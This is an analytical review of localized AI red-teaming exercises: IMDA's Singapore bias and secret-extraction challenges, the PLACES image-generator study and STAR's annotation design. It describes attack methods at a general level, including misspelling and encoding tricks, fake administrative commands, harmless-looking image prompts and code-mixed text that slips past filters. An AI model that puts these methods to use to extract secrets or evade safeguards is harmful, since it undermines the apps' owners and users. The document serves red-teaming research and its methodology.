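The organisers told the red-teamers to write as ordinary users would and to avoid hacking tricks. Annotators were to reward only conversations that could happen naturally and showed a local setting, for instance through names or holidays. In one approved example, a user asked how to tell the boss that a colleague who might become pregnant should perhaps not stay.

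This instruction directs testers towards failures that affect people who aren't trying to cause them, but it was hard to follow strictly. Another approved example in the testers' guide had the user declare that women can't hold positions of authority, and the guide also suggested presenting a prejudice as a long-standing tradition. Some real users do talk like this, but the results from such prompts mainly show that a model can go along with a prejudice the user has voiced.

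IMDA concludes that cultural bias is not uncommon in everyday use. The exercise can't show how common it is, because the red-teamers were looking for bias and earned points for finding it. Measuring its frequency would require a sample of real, ordinary conversations.

Flattering questions, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which Korean province has the prettiest people, often drew a stereotype, perhaps because the models' training had focused on avoiding insults. The Chinese team also noticed what the University of Tokyo account calls "overcompensation for bias", in which some models favoured a marginalised group without any factual basis, for example by claiming that people in the countryside live better than those in big cities.

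### What the scoring rewarded

A failure earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two, one point if it took three, and nothing if it took more. There were bonuses of five points for failures in four different categories, five points for every five failures in a single category, and ten points for every ten unique failures from a team.

Suppose one tester finds ten single-prompt failures, all about gender, and another finds two in each of the five categories. Both earn 30 points for the failures and 10 in category bonuses. The scoring therefore gave testers almost no reason to switch categories once they had found something that worked.

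The scoring rule gave testers a strong reason to be brief. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the accepted failures took a single prompt and treats this as a sign of how easily the models produced bias. The scoring rule must explain some of that figure, because a tester who used three prompts did more work for a third of the points. IMDA wanted short prompts so that it could turn the data into an automated test. An organiser who cares about harms that build up slowly, such as a chatbot gradually beginning to echo a user's contempt for a neighbour, would need a different rule.

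China, India and South Korea won the team prizes, in that order. Mandarin and Hindi were the two languages in which IMDA did not find the models clearly worse than in English. Teams won by the number and variety of failures they found, so the prizes do not show in which languages the models were weakest.

### What the acceptance rates mean

The red-teamers submitted 2,209 failures during the event, and annotators accepted 1,335. Of the accepted failures, 69.4% were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. Most of this gap reflects how many failures people submitted in each language rather than a difference in safety. Regional languages made up 62.5% of submissions, so they would have made up the same share of accepted failures if annotators had accepted regional-language and English submissions at equal rates.

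The testers may have submitted more in regional languages because they could reuse their English prompts. The English round came first, so they had already practised for two hours when the regional round began.

The acceptance rates are more informative, though they need care too:

| Accepted failures, out of those submitted | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47.2%) | 245 of 352 (69.6%) |
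| Geography and national identity | 88 of 180 (48.9%) | 214 of 330 (64.8%) |
| Race, religion and ethnicity | 115 of 207 (55.6%) | 190 of 298 (63.8%) |
| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46.2%) | 186 of 281 (66.2%) |
| Open category | 35 of 79 (44.3%) | 92 of 119 (77.3%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49.2%) | 927 of 1,380 (67.2%) |

IMDA's "success rates", like the DEF CON figures, are shares of submissions, and IMDA doesn't give the number of attempts. A tester might have 100 conversations in Thai and submit ten, of which the annotator accepts seven, then have 20 conversations in English and submit ten, of which the annotator accepts five. Thai would have the higher acceptance rate (70% against 50%) but the lower attack success rate (7% against 25%).

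According to the University of Tokyo account, the teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India said it was easier to get harmful responses in English, while the other five found their own languages easier. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI*, a summary from January 2025, also mentions that some countries found English easier. Yet IMDA lists Indonesian and Malay among the languages with high acceptance rates.

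Different people also judged the two sets. IMDA's staff scored the English submissions, while each country's annotator scored those in its regional language. That annotator belonged to the same six-person delegation as the red-teamers, and the delegations were competing for prizes, so even an annotator who tried to be fair might have given a teammate the benefit of the doubt.

The English scores could have erred in the other direction, because a Singaporean official reading about Vietnamese attitudes to the young might not see the harm. The gap between English and regional languages was 33 percentage points in the open category, which held the most local harms, but only 8 points for race, religion and ethnicity, and race and religion were Singapore's own top concerns. One would expect this pattern if the English judges missed unfamiliar harms, though the models might really have been weaker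 on local subjects in local languages.

The choice of models is another possible explanation, as IMDA's tables of supported languages suggest. Three of the four models supported Mandarin, and three supported Hindi. No more than two supported any other regional language, and only SEA-LION supported Malay. Since every country tested three models, all the teams except China's and India's must have had at least one model that did not officially support their language. China and India are also the two countries whose languages did not show clearly worse results. The exercise may have measured the effect of using models in languages they do not officially support. That is a risk for users, but it needs a different fix from a safety failure in a supported language.

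Annotators accepted 1,887 of the online round's 3,104 submissions, or 60.8%, close to the 60.4% accepted at the in-person event. The online testers found about six accepted failures each over 12 days, while the invited experts found about 30 each in four hours. The training, the prizes and working in a room full of colleagues could all have contributed, so the difference can't be attributed to expertise.

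### Leading questions, weak models and mismatched prompts

The most productive technique was to make a model choose from a short list of biased options. IMDA acknowledges that a forced choice may not reveal a bias, and that early observations suggested models might pick whichever group the prompt named first. A model that chose at random between two groups would name the stereotyped one half the time, so a tester who asked 20 such questions would have about ten "failures" to submit. Asking each question again with the groups in the opposite order would expose most of these.

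Some models were also too weak in the regional languages for a fair test of their safety. They answered in the wrong language or mixed several, and the Thai team complained of gibberish in Russian and symbols.

The red-teamers wrote different prompts for different models, so IMDA warns against comparing the models directly. It also notes that six people can't represent all the cultures within a country. *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), Humane Intelligence's paper on the exercise, gives the exercise's main aim as setting a baseline for how AI performs across cultures. A baseline is useful if somebody can repeat the measurement, but nobody could have repeated this one exactly without a shared set of prompts.

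The exercise was better at finding harms than at measuring them. It collected 1,335 examples, many of which an outsider would have struggled to write or recognise. Any developer could learn from these examples, even if they didn't trust the percentages.

### The 2026 exercise

The second exercise took place in Singapore from 19 to 21 January 2026. IMDA ran it with Terra Systems, a technology and security company, and invited teams from the nine original countries and from Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) reports more than 80 red-teamers. Each partner institute was to nominate five, which would make 70, and the acknowledgements list 68. The larger figure may therefore include other participants.

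The testers came from AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. They trained on a practice app, then had three hours for the challenge, half in English and half in a regional language. Getting past the protection in each of seven simulated apps revealed a "flag", a string of text that proved the tester had succeeded. The apps included a chatbot with almost no safeguards, a vending-machine assistant that could make purchases, a coding assistant and a system that processed invoices.

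In each country, the apps ran on either Google's Gemma 3 or a version of SEA-LION that AI Singapore built on Gemma. Both models have 27 billion parameters and come from the same family, so the results may not hold for other models. IMDA had the tasks machine-translated, and the partner institutes checked the translations.

Data leakage is what Feffer and colleagues would call a consentive risk, because almost everyone agrees that an app shouldn't give away a password. The 2026 exercise therefore didn't need annotators, who had been the most difficult part of the 2024 exercise. It also lost what the workshops had contributed, because every country looked for the same seven leaks. Local knowledge could help people cause a leak but could not add a harm to the list. In an interview for GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), one of the organisers explained the change of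 subject as a move from models to applications, where the public has most contact with AI.

The scoring favoured speed. An easy task was worth up to 450 points and a hard one up to 500, and the value of each fell as more people solved it. Hard tasks were worth so little extra that it made sense to solve the easy ones first, as quickly as possible. A tester who found a second, different way to the same flag got no extra points, although a developer would have wanted to know about both. Everybody solved at least one task in each language, but only six people solved all seven tasks in both languages.

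### Success by type of attack

IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated success per attempt, a better measure than the share of submissions, which it published in 2024.

| Type of attack | How it works | English | Regional languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token sensitivity | Changes spelling, characters or encoding so that filters miss the request | 21.59% | 52.54% | +31.0 |
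| Linguistic asymmetry | Hides the intent in wording the app understands less well | 48.15% | 58.90% | +10.8 |
| Instructional displacement | Presents the request as a task that overrides the app's rules | 46.28% | 47.25% | +1.0 |
| Social and cultural framing | Uses politeness, authority or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% | −11.3 |

Nearly all of the overall difference comes from token sensitivity. The simple average across the four attack types is 38% for English and 46% for regional languages, but without token sensitivity both averages are 44%. GovInsider reported that the apps were "far more secure" in English, but these figures support that for only one of the four types.

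The large gap for token sensitivity is plausible, given how models break up unusual text. Some of the apps also used keyword filters, and a filter designed for English may miss the same word in Burmese. If so, part of the weakness is in the app's design, and a developer could fix it without retraining the model.

IMDA doesn't publish the number of attempts behind each percentage, which would help readers judge how reliable it is. One persistent tester can change a result considerably. If ten testers each succeed on their second attempt, the rate is 50% (10 successes in 20 attempts), but if an eleventh needs 58 attempts, it drops to 14% (11 in 78). The regional figures are averages across countries, which limits how far any one tester can move them but gives a country with very few attempts as much weight as one with hundreds.

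Practice may also have affected the results. The seven tasks were identical in both languages, so anyone who had solved a task once knew what kind of approach worked. If the English half came first, practice would have raised the regional rates.

### Why cultural framing worked less well in regional languages

Attacks that used social and cultural framing succeeded less often in regional languages than in English, even though local knowledge should help most with this type of attack. IMDA does not explain the difference, and several explanations are possible.

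The models may have missed the social cues. Most of their training text is probably in English, so they would have learned to obey messages written in the style of an English-speaking administrator. A polite form that carries authority in Lao or Burmese might have no effect on a model that doesn't recognise it, in which case the model would be keeping the secret because of poor comprehension.

The attacks also differed. IMDA describes the successful English ones as formal language that imitated administrative commands, and the regional ones as appeals to cultural authority, social situations or local customs. Fake commands may have worked better than appeals to custom, whatever the language. Testers also chose their own methods, and some may have turned to cultural appeals only after easier methods failed, which would mean they used those appeals on harder tasks.

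An average over 14 countries can hide opposite effects. The Singaporean team got secrets out of the apps more easily with colloquial Malay than with formal Malay translated from English. A Japanese tester succeeded with very formal, official-sounding language after an equivalent request in English had failed. Advice to use the local register would therefore need to specify which register, and testers who tried the wrong one would lower the average.

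The sorting of attacks into types may also be unreliable. IMDA puts a fake emergency notice in Burmese under social and cultural framing, but puts fake notices in English and Chinese, about emergencies and special offers, under instructional displacement. Moving a few dozen attempts between these types could shrink or reverse the 11-point difference, so a developer shouldn't conclude from it that cultural attacks are a minor threat outside English.

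The low rate doesn't make local testers less useful, because an approach that works one time in four can still find a failure that outsiders would miss.

The Vietnamese team provided some evidence that successful attack routes differ between languages. Its members finished the easy tasks within 30 minutes, then tried Vietnamese prompts on apps in other regional languages, including Malay, with much less success. IMDA infers that each language has its own weaknesses. It would have been fairer to have Malay speakers rewrite the same approaches in Malay, because sending Vietnamese prompts to a Malay app changes more than the language of the attack.

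### The Khmer case

In one of IMDA's examples, a Cambodian tester got a secret from an app in one attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts in English. The two published accounts differ on what the tester did.

In February, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) described a tester who tried 58 techniques over 1.09 hours in English. In the one example given, the tester argued that hiding information went against the app's own instructions. In Khmer, simply asking whether the app knew any special words worked at once. The June report says instead that the tester used the same generic question in both languages. By the February account, the tester got lucky with an easy question in Khmer, whereas by the June account the language made the difference.

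Even the June version is weak evidence. The report also shows that the same Khmer question failed against one flag and succeeded against another, so the single successful attempt was partly luck. With 68 testers working on seven tasks, there would be 476 pairs of English and regional results, and the most extreme pairs would show a large difference even if the languages were equally safe on average.

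A second Khmer example, in which an app revealed its password, has a similar problem because the English prompt asked for hints, while the Khmer one was framed as a request for a language lesson. IMDA suggests that this framing may have helped the attack. Each case is a good reason to test apps in Khmer, but they do not show how much less safe the apps are in Khmer than in English. An organiser told GovInsider that the team could not say for certain which tokens or syntax patterns had caused such differences.

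### Follow-on exercises

IMDA wrote in early 2025 that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was looking to run a similar exercise covering more of India's regions and languages other than Hindi. As of December 2026, IndiaAI does not seem to have published results from one. It has supported five related projects, which India's Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in October 2025. They were chosen from more than 400 proposals and cover subjects such as detecting deepfakes and auditing bias. These projects build tools and don't bring together testers from different regions.

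Open Source For You's *IndiaAI Pushes Open Source LLMs With Strict Bias Checks* reports that Indian officials have also told developers of state-backed models to check them before release for stereotypes about caste, gender, food practices, region, language, ethnicity and religion. Indian testers in the 2024 exercise had found several of these kinds of stereotype, including a model that linked smelly food with the state of Uttar Pradesh. At a summit session in February 2026, a speaker from Humane Intelligence argued for structured red-teaming with subject experts, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026).

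*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) describes a project on evaluation methods across languages, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *AILuminate Multimodal* reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, has begun developing safety tests that combine text and images in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. In July 2026, Microsoft announced a network of universities, researchers and regional experts to help test its AI (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

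Singapore also tests individual products. In its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, testers questioned a Thai bank's staff-benefits chatbot in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. GovInsider reports that one prompt in Thai got the chatbot to name particular shares in a way that could be taken as investment advice. This exercise was smaller than flying in teams from 14 countries, but it showed the bank a failure in a product it was using.

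Some of the organisers want governments to run such exercises regularly. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, compare the 2024 Singapore exercise with two in the United States. The first US exercise ran online, was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. Its 30 highest scorers formed the pool for the second, held in person at a security conference. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the approach can spread to most countries developing AI, but they give no success rates for the three exercises. The paper's authors include people from IMDA and Humane Intelligence.

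### What to copy and what to change

The 2024 workshops are the part most worth copying. They took only two online meetings, and they added caste to the list and corrected the Vietnamese age category, which had been backwards. An organiser should also keep the open category, and could reserve a place for harms that affect small groups so that these can be included without a vote. Where a harm allows it, a flag like those used in 2026 prevents a lot of argument.

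Recruitment could combine the Singaporean and American methods. Partner institutes are good at finding people with particular languages, while open enrolment can reach people no institute would nominate. Choosing finalists by score alone would be risky because the top 30 might all speak the same two languages.

Recording every attempt, including the ones that fail, would fix the largest gap in the 2024 results. Having half of each team start in the regional language would also help. Suppose attacks are equally likely to succeed in Thai and English, but practice raises the success rate from 30% in the first round to 40% in the second. If everyone starts in English, Thai will look 10 points less safe, whereas if half start in each language, both will average 35%.

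Testers should still be free to invent their own prompts. Afterwards, the organisers can sample those prompts, have speakers prepare versions in each language, and run each version several times on every model. IMDA already recommends repeated runs to developers, and with flags a program can check the answers. To separate the effects of culture and language, the organisers could borrow the design of *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, which paired each directly translated prompt with a version adapted to local culture. The adapted prompts succeeded more often in all 16 combinations of four languages and four small models, by 9.3 percentage points on average.

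For harms that need human judgement, each language should have at least two annotators who aren't on a competing team, and people from each country should judge its English submissions too. Scoring should give the most points to failures that nobody else has found, including new ways to trigger known ones. It should also allow for longer conversations. Participants in 2024 suggested inviting students and volunteers with more time to write careful prompts, which would suit longer conversations better than a two-hour contest.

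Neither exercise included a group of outsiders with the same tasks, training and time as the local teams. Adding one would be awkward at an event meant to celebrate regional expertise, but even five English-speaking testers with a translation tool would give the organisers something to compare those teams with.

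## Recruiting through local communities: the PLACES study

*Going PLACES*, a study of image generators, comes closer to the comparison with outsiders that the Singapore exercises lacked. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, and compared their prompts with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an open online contest with the same interface. The students' work, collected in a dataset called PLACES, is an example of localized red-teaming, in which people test for harms in the languages and norms of the place where they live.

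The students clearly wrote about different things than the contest's volunteers did. It is less clear how much of the difference came from local recruitment, because the two efforts also differed in size, instructions, pay and the models tested.

### The open contest

Adversarial Nibbler asked volunteers for prompts that look harmless but produce a harmful image. A prompt that mentions ketchup or red paint, for instance, can produce an image of what looks like blood. A volunteer typed a prompt, saw up to 12 images from several unnamed models, and picked one that seemed harmful. The volunteer then labelled the attack route, the type of harm and any group the image targeted, and rewrote the prompt to describe what the image showed.

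*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. The organisers advertised it on X and on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and ran hackathons at colleges including Harvard. Volunteers competed for places on a leaderboard and could write up their findings for a workshop. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something.

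The organisers estimated where volunteers lived from visits to the prompt-entry page, rather than asking them. About 57% of visitors were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe, 7% in Latin America and none in Africa. These shares are based on only 193 visitors and aren't weighted by how many prompts each person wrote. One volunteer tried about 7,000 prompts and supplied about 37% of the round's submissions, so the data could be heavily skewed towards wherever that person lives.

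### Recruiting and training the students

Rastogi and colleagues chose four universities outside the national capitals and away from India's big metropolitan areas. They were in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, Mangalore in the southern Indian state of Karnataka, and Phagwara in the northern state of Punjab. Each contract covered up to 200 students and 15 faculty supervisors, who were to produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks.

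The Karnataka partner was St. Joseph Engineering College (SJEC). According to SJEC's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, more than 300 students registered. The college picked 150 for their interest and suitability and divided them into ten groups of 15, each under a faculty coordinator. The participants were local, but they were also keen and screened, and most were probably engineering students.

Under the contracts, the universities received an average of $120 to $150 for each student and supervisor, or $10 to $12.50 a week, and decided how to use the money. The two Indian universities gave students a fixed reward and set weekly quotas. Those in Ghana and Nigeria paid by the prompt and added incentives such as certificates or internet data. Paying by the prompt can encourage repetition, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's crowdworkers, but in PLACES the supervisors checked the students'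 submissions.

Online workshops introduced the students to image generators, types of harm and harmless-looking prompts. At campus events, the students then brainstormed local metaphors and symbols that a model might misread. Supervisors gave daily guidance and met the researchers weekly. The researchers encouraged longer prompts that drew on the students' own lives, their surroundings and the language they preferred to speak. Each month, the researchers sent examples to follow, such as a request for the house of a primary-school teacher in Kano, and examples to avoid, such as red paint, national flowers and short phrases like "Indian man".

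### What the students submitted

The students submitted 26,139 harmful images with their prompts. Rastogi and colleagues compared these with 3,025 submissions from the contest.

| | Contest | Ghana | Nigeria | Karnataka | Punjab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 3,025 | 6,565 | 5,152 | 7,536 | 6,886 |
| Different prompts | 2,396 | 4,977 | 4,805 | 5,547 | 5,286 |
| Identified submitters | 104 | 81 | 183 | 140 | 120 |
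| Prompts with a cultural reference | 74% | 56% | 71% | 55% | 50% |

The four sites had a total of 524 identified submitters. The true number may be slightly higher, because 58% of the Karnataka records lack an identifier. But the college selected 150 students and the remaining records identify 140, so few people can be missing.

Some themes, such as violence, professions and nudity, came up at every site, but others were regional. When the researchers mapped the prompts by meaning, Karnataka, Nigeria and Ghana each had distinct clusters, and the two Indian sites shared another. Stereotypes were the most common type of harm in PLACES, and sexual images were fairly rare. In the contest's first round, by contrast, volunteers labelled 55% of their submissions as sexual and 27% as stereotypes.

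Many of the students' examples involve things the models couldn't draw. Asked for a surgeon who was Ewe, a people of Ghana and neighbouring countries, a model produced a white man operating on a sheep. Anyone could spot that error, but few outsiders would have thought of the request. Another model image showed the Hindu goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of a veena, the stringed instrument she traditionally holds. An outsider could easily have typed her name and then missed the mistake.

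Some of these failures, such as drawing burgers when asked for an Indian street snack, reflect gaps in a model's knowledge more than danger. The students tested seven models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, and newer image generators may depict Ghanaian buses and Indian food more accurately.

### Harms that fitted no existing category

The submission form named four types of harm: sexual images, violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment. Students could also choose "other" for either the harm or the attack route and explain in their own words. They did so for 15.3% of submissions. A language model grouped these explanations, and two of the researchers then read and labelled each group.

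Some comments described broken religious norms, such as people entering a Hindu temple in sandals. Others concerned local laws and customs. A student in India flagged an image of peacocks kept as pets, which the country's wildlife law forbids. Still others involved omens and taboos, such as a broken mirror or Ga fishermen in Ghana working on a Tuesday. Rastogi and colleagues call the mismatch between standard safety categories and local moral boundaries "normative dissonance".

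It is sometimes unclear whether the model did anything wrong. One student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a handshake, where the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. Nothing in the prompt called for that mistake. But the student who asked for Ga fishermen on a Tuesday, when fishing is taboo, got what the prompt described, and the same picture would have been unobjectionable on a Wednesday. Refusing the request would frustrate a teacher who wanted to illustrate the taboo. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in such cases.

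The contest's volunteers had already found breaches of religious practice, including forbidden food, and poor depictions of African and Asian landmarks. The students added many new kinds of example, including rituals, wildlife law and bad omens.

The comments also depended on how people used the form. Students in Ghana and Punjab wrote them for about 21% of submissions, but students in Nigeria did so for only 0.3%, so the researchers left Nigeria out of this analysis. Nigerian students probably met more harms outside the four categories than they reported in comments. They used the hate category more than students at the other sites did, and may have put local harms there.

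ShieldGemma 2, an automated image filter, rated 55.5% of the submitted images as safe. It has categories for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, but none for stereotypes or omens. The rating therefore doesn't show whether the filter missed real harms or the students had a broader idea of harm.

### Did local recruitment cause the difference?

Only 83 prompts appear in both PLACES and the contest data, which Rastogi and colleagues take as a sign that nearly all of PLACES is new. But this small overlap is weak evidence about local recruitment, because people who write freely rarely produce the same sentence twice. The four PLACES sites had hardly any prompts in common with each other either. Their counts of distinct prompts add up to 20,615, and the table's total for PLACES is 20,553, so at most 62 prompts could have come from more than one site, or 82 using the slightly different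 total in the paper's text.

The language counts are hard to interpret too. The researchers found between 25 and 55 languages at each site, compared with 21 in the contest. But each site had about twice as many different prompts as the contest, and PLACES as a whole had over eight times as many, which gives rare languages more chances to appear. The program that identified the languages also made errors. The researchers dropped Greek and Russian from their list of the most frequent languages because they were implausible for the regions, but Japanese and Indonesian remained in the results.

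Contest prompts mentioned something specific to a culture more often than the students' prompts did (74% versus 58%). A likely reason is that volunteers often named artists, whose names count as cultural references. In the contest's first round, the words most strongly associated with sexual images included the names of illustrators such as Greg Rutkowski and Alphonse Mucha.

The students' cultural references covered a wider range, with more about food, places, rituals, social life and law. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to find and sort the references. In a test on 93 prompts, the model was 99% accurate at detecting whether a prompt contained any cultural reference, but it found only a quarter of the references to food and a third of those to belief.

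Much of the contest material that looked least like PLACES came from a single submitter, so one person's habits also affected the comparison. In their own analysis, Quaye and colleagues kept only a random sample of the entries from the volunteer who had supplied 37% of the submissions. Without a similar limit, a comparison of open and local recruitment partly compares one prolific submitter with hundreds of students.

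The coaching is probably the biggest difficulty. The researchers asked students for local references and discouraged red paint and blood, which had been common in the contest. These instructions would have moved anyone's prompts in the observed direction. A volunteer in Boston who received the same advice might have written about Boston. Still, all four sites got similar coaching and produced different clusters, so the students' surroundings must have mattered as well.

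The contest's second round partly tests local recruitment without the universities. It ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and targeted Sub-Saharan Africa through developer conferences, webinars and an event in Lagos. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that 83 of its 111 participants came from the region, representing 14 countries. Only 127 of 3,716 prompts, about 3%, used African languages, although the organisers had set a challenge for prompts in native languages. In PLACES, about 20% of prompts switched languages within a sentence, but that figure includes all languages and comes from a different method.

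Participants in the second round found local harms. Some objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people in their area associate cats with witchcraft. Rastogi and colleagues give the same example from their work in Nigeria, so the university programme may not have been necessary to find this harm.

This African round also complicates the comparison with PLACES. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) counts 6,105 prompts over four rounds of the contest, and Rastogi and colleagues used 3,025 submissions. The first round produced only about 1,500, so the comparison data must include later submissions, some possibly from Africa. But Rastogi and colleagues describe the contest's participants using the first round's regional shares. If African volunteers wrote part of the "non-local" data, the comparison could understate what local recruitment adds.

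The two groups also tested different sets of models. The first-round volunteers tested DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, while the students tested Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and MUSE. Different models could fail on different prompts even if the same people wrote them.

To separate these causes, an organiser could recruit local students and outside volunteers, then give half of each group the coaching and the other half the contest's original instructions. Everyone would test the same models and write the same number of prompts. If coached outsiders did nearly as well as coached locals, a developer could save a lot of money. The PLACES data suggest that coached outsiders would do noticeably worse, at least on failures like the goddess with the guitar, but they don't show how large the gap would be.

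### Which local people take part

All the PLACES participants came from universities, and Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that students are younger, more educated and probably more exposed to Western media than most people in their regions. A Ga fisherman might have objected to different images than a student in Cape Coast did. The training materials were also in English, which may have led students to use English more.

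Another Google project recruited by expertise. Google Research's *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes a pilot in Sub-Saharan Africa in which 155 experts helped to write 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages. The organisers first chose sensitive topics that mattered in Africa, such as health, then looked for people with professional or academic knowledge of them and trained them to write the queries. Recruiting experts should work better for finding bad medical advice, for example, while a large group of students is more likely to raise topics that nobody had listed.

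### The code-mixing filter test

Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether code-mixing helps prompts get past text filters. They used Google Translate to turn the non-English parts of the mixed-language prompts into English. They then ran the original and translated versions through two filters, ShieldGemma, which looks for harmful requests, and Perspective API, which scores toxicity.

| Share of prompts | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
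|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English, but 39% of those (2.13% of all prompts) passed in their code-mixed form. Perspective passed 25% of the prompts it had flagged in English. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-mixed prompts can get around filters that would catch the English version.

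But many prompts changed rating in the opposite direction. Of the prompts that Perspective flagged in mixed form, 24% passed in English, almost the same as the 25% of prompts flagged in English that passed in mixed form. By the same reasoning, translating a prompt into English would also count as an attack on the filter. Perspective flagged about 209 of every 1,000 prompts in English and 206 in mixed form, so mixing languages barely changed how many it flagged overall.

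Much of this is probably inconsistency near the cut-off. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as unsafe, so a prompt that scores 0.51 in English and 0.49 when mixed changes rating even though its score barely changes. Any small change of wording could have the same effect. One request, for a man holding a rope, was rated safe in English but plainly misrated as unsafe when it used the Hausa word for rope, *igiya*.

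The evidence is a little stronger for ShieldGemma, which flagged about 55 prompts per 1,000 in English and 49 in mixed form. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts tested. If it was about 4,100, or 20% of the distinct prompts in PLACES, then ShieldGemma rated about 88 prompts unsafe in English but safe in mixed form, and about 65 the other way around. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. For Perspective, the corresponding numbers would be about 217 and 204, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

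Rewording the English prompts in English and counting how many ratings changed would give a baseline. If 20% of flagged prompts passed after rewording, a rate of 25% after mixing languages would be unremarkable. A fuller test would also generate images from both versions, because the ratings alone don't show whether mixed prompts produced worse images. The students had tried to write harmless-looking text, so a text filter that passed it may have been working correctly. The earlier experiments with romanised and respelled Hindi are better evidence that mixed language weakens safeguards, because they measured harmful answers.

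### The welfare of the testers

The researchers warned the students that some images might be distressing and told them they could leave at any time without consequences. They also shared links to psychological support and advice such as working in short sessions and taking breaks. In Punjab, they also budgeted for a counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service, or about 47 people if all 120 submitters had access.

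This shows substantial demand for counselling, but not that the work harmed 39% of the students. Some may have gone to talk about exams or family, and there was no comparison group of students who had a free counsellor but did no red-teaming. The study mentions no counsellor at the other three sites, where students may have needed one just as much.

Each student in Punjab saw roughly 5,000 images in 12 weeks, assuming they tried about ten prompts for each one they submitted, as volunteers in the contest's first round did. Most of the images would have been harmless. The students submitted about 44 different prompts each, and every prompt produced 12 images, so the submitted prompts alone produced more than 500 images per student. Supervisors had to check the harmful images. Punjab had at most 15 supervisors, so each would have checked at least 450 on average.

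*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers, unlike content moderators, help to create the distressing content they see. Localized testing could make the distress worse, because organisers ask people to draw on their own lives and then look at demeaning pictures of their own community.

Students may also have been less free to leave than they appear. Those in India had weekly quotas, those in Africa lost income if they stopped, and all of them answered to faculty at their own university. Some might have found it awkward to tell a lecturer that the pictures upset them. Organisers who recruit through universities should provide every site with a counsellor who doesn't report to the supervisors, offer the supervisors counselling too, and pay students for training and breaks as well as for prompts.

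## Deciding who judges whether an output is harmful

In PLACES, the students chose which images to submit as harmful, and local supervisors checked them. Many developers instead send outputs to separate annotators. A failure is recorded only if somebody labels it as one, so annotators who all share a background can miss harms that a varied team of attackers found. If testers get a chatbot to produce 40 caste insults and the annotators recognise ten, the developer records ten failures and counts the other 30 answers as safe.

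### Matching annotators to the harm

STAR, a 2024 Google DeepMind study by Weidinger and colleagues, was the main experiment of its time on this question. In it, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, and 286 people judged the conversations. Many participants did both. All of them lived in the United States, and they tested only in English.

A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template at random. The instructions specified which safety rule to break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking something up. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a target group by race, gender or both. The tester chose the topic. The random instructions spread the attacks fairly evenly across the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, where recruitment fell short. They also let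 the researchers study combinations of race and gender. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

These instructions gave the organisers more control, but did not clearly make the testing broader. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and DEF CON into 20 themes, and concluded that STAR's tighter instructions had not caused more clustering. But by their counts, the three largest themes made up 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON. STAR's largest themes were gender bias, racism and medicine, all of which were in the instructions. Generated instructions seem to be a good way to cover an existing list of harms evenly.

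Two annotators judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For attacks on a demographic group, the annotators normally belonged to that group. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator, matched to the conversation in the same way, read it and both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Judging took 1,622 hours, slightly more than the attacks took.

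To measure the effect of matching, the researchers also gave some conversations to outsiders. Members of the targeted group found a violation in 50% of the hate speech conversations, while outsiders found one in 41%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. For stereotypes the rates were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. The paper also gives two conflicting combined rates for outsiders. The separate rates are probably more reliable, because a combined rate should not fall below both of its parts.

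Even the hate speech gap needs careful interpretation, because members and outsiders mostly judged different conversations. Only 17% of the conversations in this comparison had annotators of both kinds. Outsiders also seemed more likely than members to object when a user said something prejudiced and the model failed to challenge it, so a panel made up only of members might miss a few failures that outsiders would have recorded.

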